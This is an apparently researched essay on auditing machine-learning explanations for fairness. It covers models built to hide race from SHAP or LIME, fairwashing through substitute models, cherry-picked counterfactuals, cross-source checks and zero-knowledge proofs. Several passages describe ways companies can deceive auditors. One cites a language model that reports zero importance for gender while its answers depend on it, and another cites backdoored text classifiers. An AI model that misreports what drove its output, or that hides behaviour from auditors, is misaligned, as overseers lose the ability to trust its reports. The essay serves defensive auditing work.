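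An auditor can check for sampling noise by computing the explanation several times. If race ranks first in one run and fifth in the next, more samples should help. They won't reveal a concealed feature, though, because the model produces the same misleading outputs for all of them. For the concealed German Credit model, SHAP ranked the decoy first for every borrower, which shows that a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

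Choices about how to represent the data are harder to judge, because the explanation would be the same whether a developer grouped ages into bands to keep a form simple or to make age look less important. The auditor can also ask for the explanation with the original ages, and should decide which representation to use before seeing any results.

A model can behave differently on real and artificial inputs without bad intent. Taufiq and colleagues describe a model that is perfect on all real data but behaves arbitrarily elsewhere, so its SHAP values could be badly wrong by accident. Carmichael and Scheirer add that a company might disguise its model's behaviour to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying the model. An auditor who finds such a difference therefore still has to investigate whether the forbidden feature changes decisions about real people.

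### How much a low attribution proves

Suppose a regulator uses SHAP to audit 100 credit models. Seventy ignore race, 20 use it openly, and 10 use it but hide it from SHAP. The regulator finds the 20 open cases and clears the other 80, including the 10 that hide their use of race. A cleared model then has a 12.5% chance of using race, compared with 30% before the audit. If all 30 models that use race hid it, the regulator would clear all 100, and the chance would still be 30%.

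A low attribution is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, and how much it should count depends on who built the model and what they stood to lose. A hospital team checking its own model has little reason to deceive itself, but a lender that would be fined for using race has a reason to hide it, so the same SHAP chart from the lender should reassure a regulator much less. A high attribution for race deserves attention in either case, because a company is unlikely to manipulate an explanation to incriminate itself.

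A stronger test is to change only the suspect feature, such as race, in real applicants' records and resubmit them. Under the COMPAS rule, changing a person's race between African American and another group would always reverse the decision. Because all other values stay real, the altered record usually looks much more like a real case than LIME's noisy inputs do. A model that classified it as artificial might also misclassify real people with similar records.

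This works only if the altered records are realistic. If an auditor raises a community's share of white residents and leaves the other groups' shares alone, the total exceeds 100%, and a manipulated model could classify the record as a test. The auditor should also change whatever logically depends on the feature. Where that is too difficult, the auditor can use matched pairs of real people who differ in race but are otherwise similar. This avoids artificial inputs, although the match will never be exact.

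The auditor should also compare outcomes between groups. A table of the COMPAS rule's decisions by race would expose it even if SHAP did not. Explanations cannot replace this comparison. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes an intervention that consistently changed a classifier's explanations but did not change the disparity between demographic groups. The study inferred group membership from the text of the documents, so its measure of disparity is rough.

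Direct tests require queries, and an auditor who used them only on the features that an explanation ranks highest would miss a hidden feature. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a language model's answer about which of two job candidates was good at maths depended on gender, but the model gave gender zero importance when explaining its answer. The paper's remedy is to reserve a minimum share of the checks for every factor, whatever importance the model reports. The case concerns a model's description of itself, but the remedy makes equal sense for SHAP and LIME. A credit audit would test race and sex on real records even if both had attributions of zero.

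*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of language models that classify text and give written reasons, calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates". It recommends quick checks of the explanations for routine cases and counterfactual tests for riskier ones. A lender could run SHAP on all decisions and directly change race in a random sample of them, plus any that SHAP or the mismatch test flags. The random sample is essential because SHAP and the mismatch test will miss a model that successfully hides its use of race.

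Changing one feature at a time can still miss proxies that can substitute for one another, so the auditor may have to change them together or rely on the comparison between groups. All these tests assume that the company answers the auditor's queries with the same model it uses on customers.

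## When the audited company controls the answers

Suppose a lender runs two models. One decides real applications and uses the applicant's sex. The other ignores sex and runs only on the test page the lender built for the regulator. The regulator can take a thousand real records, change the sex on each and resubmit them, and no decision will change. The explanations will also be accurate, but they will describe a model the lender never uses for real applications.

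This is one form of fairwashing, making an unfair model look fair through a misleading explanation or a substitute model. In another form, the lender has only one model but explains it with a simpler, fairer one that usually gives the same decision. Even if the two agree on 95% of applications, the other 5% could include most of the people whom the real model refused because of their sex. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations made for one group of people fit other people, and even other models, about equally well, so an auditor cannot detect them just by looking for a drop in fidelity.

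The theory of query counts assumes truthful answers, and the mismatch test detects only models that treat artificial records differently from real ones. Neither would reveal a substitute model that treats both kinds of records alike. The auditor therefore needs either evidence that the company does not control or a way to hold the company to a single model.

### Choosing among true explanations

A company may also be able to mislead people with a true explanation. The lender in the earlier loan example could tell the applicant about missed payments and leave out the counterfactual about age. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call this cherry-picking if the reported explanation ranks below another under the company's own rule for choosing explanations, such as "report the one that changes the fewest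 features".

They tested whether an auditor could catch it on Adult, a public set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The imaginary company avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor had the company's code and its stated rule, and could generate the same ten candidate explanations for each person.

Discrepancies appeared within the first ten people when the stated rule was to report the closest candidate. When the rule was to change the fewest features, many candidates tied, and the first ten people showed no discrepancies, but the first 100 showed eight. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten people at random will find no discrepancies about 43% of the time, and needs to check 36 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

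Even with full access, the auditor can check only the rule that the company discloses, and the company may have chosen it after seeing which explanations the rule favoured. The auditor also cannot rely on poor explanations as a warning sign. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the search that avoided the sensitive features produced explanations with fewer changes, on average, than the unrestricted search.

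Hinns and colleagues therefore trust fixed, reproducible procedures more than detection afterwards. Before the company sees any results, a regulator could prescribe the search method, the ranking, the tie-breaking rule and the random seed.

### Checking pooled explanations for consistency

Customers could also compare their letters. If the lender tells one customer that it refuses everyone who earns under €30,000 and has lived at their address for less than three years, a single customer who fits that description and got a loan disproves that claim. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases this kind of check needs.

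An explanation here consists of a region around one person and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside that region. LIME, anchors and gradient methods roughly fit this description. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor receives the decisions and explanations for randomly drawn people and estimates how many explanations have an error above some limit.

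The number of cases an auditor needs depends mainly on *λ*, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. An auditor can check an explanation of one person's decision only against other people in the same region, so small regions require many cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/*λ* in the worst case, and that a simple auditing method comes close to this limit.

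The regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a region is wide enough to include half of all applicants on each feature, and the features are independent. With two features it includes a quarter of applicants, and with three an eighth. Suppose also that the auditor wants 100 other applicants in the region, enough to measure an error of 10% to within about three percentage points either way:

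| Features | Share of applicants in the region | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 100,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | about 105 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | about 107 billion |

A lender's model with 30 features would need 13 times as many applicants as there are people in the world. Real features overlap, which helps, but accurate explanations often need much narrower regions than these. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres, with a model whose decision alternates from one sphere to the next. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

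The result applies to auditors who collect real cases. An auditor who can choose the inputs could fill a region with invented applicants, but would again depend on the company's test page. Checking anchors may still be practical for models with few features. The analysis does not cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP values does not specify a region or a rule that another customer's decision could contradict.

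Passing the check would also prove little, since an explanation can match nearby decisions and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of customers on their own cannot verify explanations of complex models, and that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model.

### Comparing the official interface with what customers see

An auditor who sees only the official interface cannot detect when a company consistently substitutes other answers for its model's own, however many queries the auditor sends. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, and propose adding a second source that the company does not control, such as the public website. Researchers comparing sources this way have already found that data from TikTok's official interface did not match what its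 users saw during the 2024 European elections.

If the two sources contain the same fields, a single disagreement is enough to raise the alarm. Often they do not. A recruitment company's official interface might have a field for gender, while its public form accepts only a CV. The auditor then has to guess gender from first names, and because some guesses will be wrong, even an honest company will produce mismatches. If the guess is right with probability *p* and the company falsifies a share *γ* of its official answers, the chance of a mismatch rises from 1 − *p* to

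$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

The auditor counts the mismatches and accuses the company only if an honest one would produce so many less than 5% of the time.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on the Adult data with a simulated company. Its real model gave women the favourable prediction at 24% of the rate for men, while the rule required at least 80%. To appear compliant, the company falsified 32% of its unfavourable answers about women on the official interface. The researchers gave everyone in the data a French first name and guessed gender from the last letter, which was right 94.2% of the time. When the audit used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, it detected the manipulation 100% of the time, but estimated the model's fairness less precisely.

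The 70% detection rate is lower than the formula suggests. An honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 cross-checks, and the auditor would accuse a company at 13. If 32% of the cross-checked answers were false, there would be about 43 mismatches and detection would be almost certain. The difference may be because the company falsified answers only about women, so most cross-checks involved people whose answers it had not changed. The formula gives roughly 70% if about 6% of cross-checked answers are false. An auditor planning a budget should therefore estimate the share of false answers among everyone checked, which may be much smaller than the share in the affected group.

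The cost depends heavily on the quality of the guess. By the same formula, this is how many cross-checks the auditor needs for a 95% chance of detection when 10% of the checked answers are false:

| Accuracy of the gender guess | Cross-checks needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 60 |
| 94.2% | about 120 |
| 80% | about 530 |
| 60% | about 6,500 |

In the formula from Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the difference between the honest and dishonest mismatch rates is *γ*(2*p* − 1). This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, so enough cross-checks would eventually reveal the difference. They conclude that below some minimum accuracy, no amount of extra data can help, but their formula supports this only if the guess is no better than a coin toss.

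However, the formula assumes that the auditor knows *p* exactly. If the auditor's estimate is wrong by two percentage points, a small manipulation can go undetected, and more cross-checks will not fix that. The company must also have no influence over the estimate, because if it persuaded the auditor that the guess was right only 85% of the time, the auditor would tolerate 26 mismatches instead of 12. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend taking the accuracy from a census or another outside source.

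The 70% detection rate also depends on how the company falsifies its answers. Across four kinds of manipulation, the rate ranged from 37% to 80%. The public website is a trustworthy source only if the company cannot recognise the auditor there. Otherwise, the company could use the substitute model on the website too.

### Proving that an explanation came from the committed model

Cryptography can hold a company to one model without making it reveal the model. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model. Nobody can work out the model from this code, and the company cannot later substitute a different model that matches it. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an outsider that it ran a particular calculation correctly on the committed model, while keeping the model secret.

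Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied these tools to LIME explanations. With a lender, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model and to LIME's settings.
2. A customer sends an application together with a random number.
3. The lender combines that number with a secret one that it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate the altered copies of the application that LIME needs. Neither side can choose copies that suit it.
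4. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model.
5. The customer's software checks the proof.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so ExpProof shortens the proof of the last step, which finds the best-fitting linear model. The lender supplies a lower bound on the error of any linear model. If the reported model's error is very close to that bound, the model must be nearly the best, and the proof does not have to repeat the search.

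With standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant called BorderLIME, which first finds a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there, took 4.85 minutes to prove. At about 1.2 minutes per standard explanation, one server could handle about 1,200 customers a day. But the server had 64 processors and the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees.

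*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) extended the idea to images. Its networks compare satellite photographs to check whether a landowner who receives carbon credits still has the trees, and a heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the result. Proving a single prediction took between about one minute, for a network with 463 parameters, and 32 minutes, for one with 23,365. The time also depended on the precision. A heatmap requires several predictions, and combining their proofs took 2.2 hours on a laptop, but checking the combined proof took less than half a second. Networks for reading chest X-rays typically have millions of parameters, so proofs of their explanations may require far more computation.

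These proofs also cover only a rounded version of the model. In ExpProof, rounding lowered the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point. In one of the settings that Esposito and colleagues tried to reduce computation, rounding changed the larger network's similarity score for a pair of images from 0.074 to 0.034. An auditor should therefore check that the company also uses the rounded version for its real decisions.

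More seriously, a correctly computed explanation can still be misleading. If a lender committed to a model designed to hide its use of race from LIME, ExpProof would certify the misleading explanation, because the lender ran LIME correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that companies might also have to prove how they trained their models. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in cryptographic certificates of accuracy or fairness, many of which cover only the model's behaviour on the audit data. The auditor should therefore use test data that are independent of the model and its training data.

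### Can explanations alone show that a model is fair?

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that post hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They use "procedural fairness" to mean that people who are alike in everything relevant to a decision should get the same kinds of explanation, whatever their race or sex.

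Their main argument is that for any method that only sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, there could be a model that treats real customers unfairly but answers exactly like a fair model on every input the method sends. The explanations of the two models would then be identical, so they could not show which one was fair.

As written, the argument contradicts their definition. They define fairness by the explanations people receive, so if two models give everyone identical explanations, both must be fair or both unfair. The argument works only if "fair" refers to how the models decide real cases. With that correction, it describes a real danger, which the COMPAS experiments had already demonstrated with concealed models.

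Even so, the conclusion is too broad. The argument holds only if the auditor's inputs differ from real applications in a way the company can exploit. If the auditor submits real customers' records and the company cannot tell them from ordinary applications, the model cannot treat the auditor's records fairly and other applications unfairly. The argument also does not cover post hoc methods that read the model directly, such as TreeSHAP and integrated gradients.

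No finite number of queries can prove that a large model never uses sex. An auditor can still certify that sex rarely changes a decision by testing enough random pairs of applications that differ only in sex, provided that the answers come from the deployed model. A single pair with different decisions is enough to prove that the model does use sex.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that fairness between groups is a causal question. It depends on how the same person would have fared as a member of another group, but each person in the data belongs to only one. If a model takes race as an input, the auditor can test this by changing the input. If it uses postcode instead, the auditor would have to know whether the applicant would have lived elsewhere had they been of another race. The auditor can't learn that from explanations or the model's code, because it depends on society.

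So the survey's claim holds for an auditor who can reach the model only through an interface the company controls. An auditor with better access can learn much more, though some questions about proxies remain open.

### What inspecting the deployed model adds

An auditor who has the deployed model and the code around it can read the list of inputs and look for instructions that treat audit requests differently. They can compute explanations with their own software. They can run any number of tests in private, so the company cannot adapt its answers. Tools such as XCount can help with tree ensembles, but a large neural network is much harder to read.

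The auditor still has to confirm that the company uses this model on its customers. The auditor can collect decision letters from customers, run their applications through the inspected model, and compare the decisions. If the company's real decisions differ from the inspected model's in 5% of cases, 59 randomly chosen letters give a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. This two-source audit doesn't require guessing the model's inputs, because the applications contain the fields the model uses. The auditor also needs to know which version of the model was in use on each date, since an ordinary update could explain a difference.

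The methods protect against different kinds of deception:

| What the company does | Two-source audit | Proof of the explanation | Inspection of the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the auditor a different model | Detects it with enough cross-checks | Prevents it if customers also check proofs against the same commitment | Detects it if the auditor compares customers' decisions |
| Computes the explanation incorrectly | Does not test this | Prevents it | Detects it, because the auditor can recompute the explanation |
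| Picks the most convenient true explanation | Does not test this | Prevents it only if the commitment fixes the whole procedure | May miss it unless a rule fixed the procedure in advance |
| Builds a model that misleads the explanation method | Does not test this | Does not prevent it | Can detect it by testing real records directly |

Inspection lets an auditor check the most, but it requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. A company worried about its trade secrets could let the auditor work on its premises and then publish a cryptographic commitment to the model. Customers could then verify that later decisions came from the inspected model without seeing it, although for now the proofs require so much computation that this is practical only for small models.
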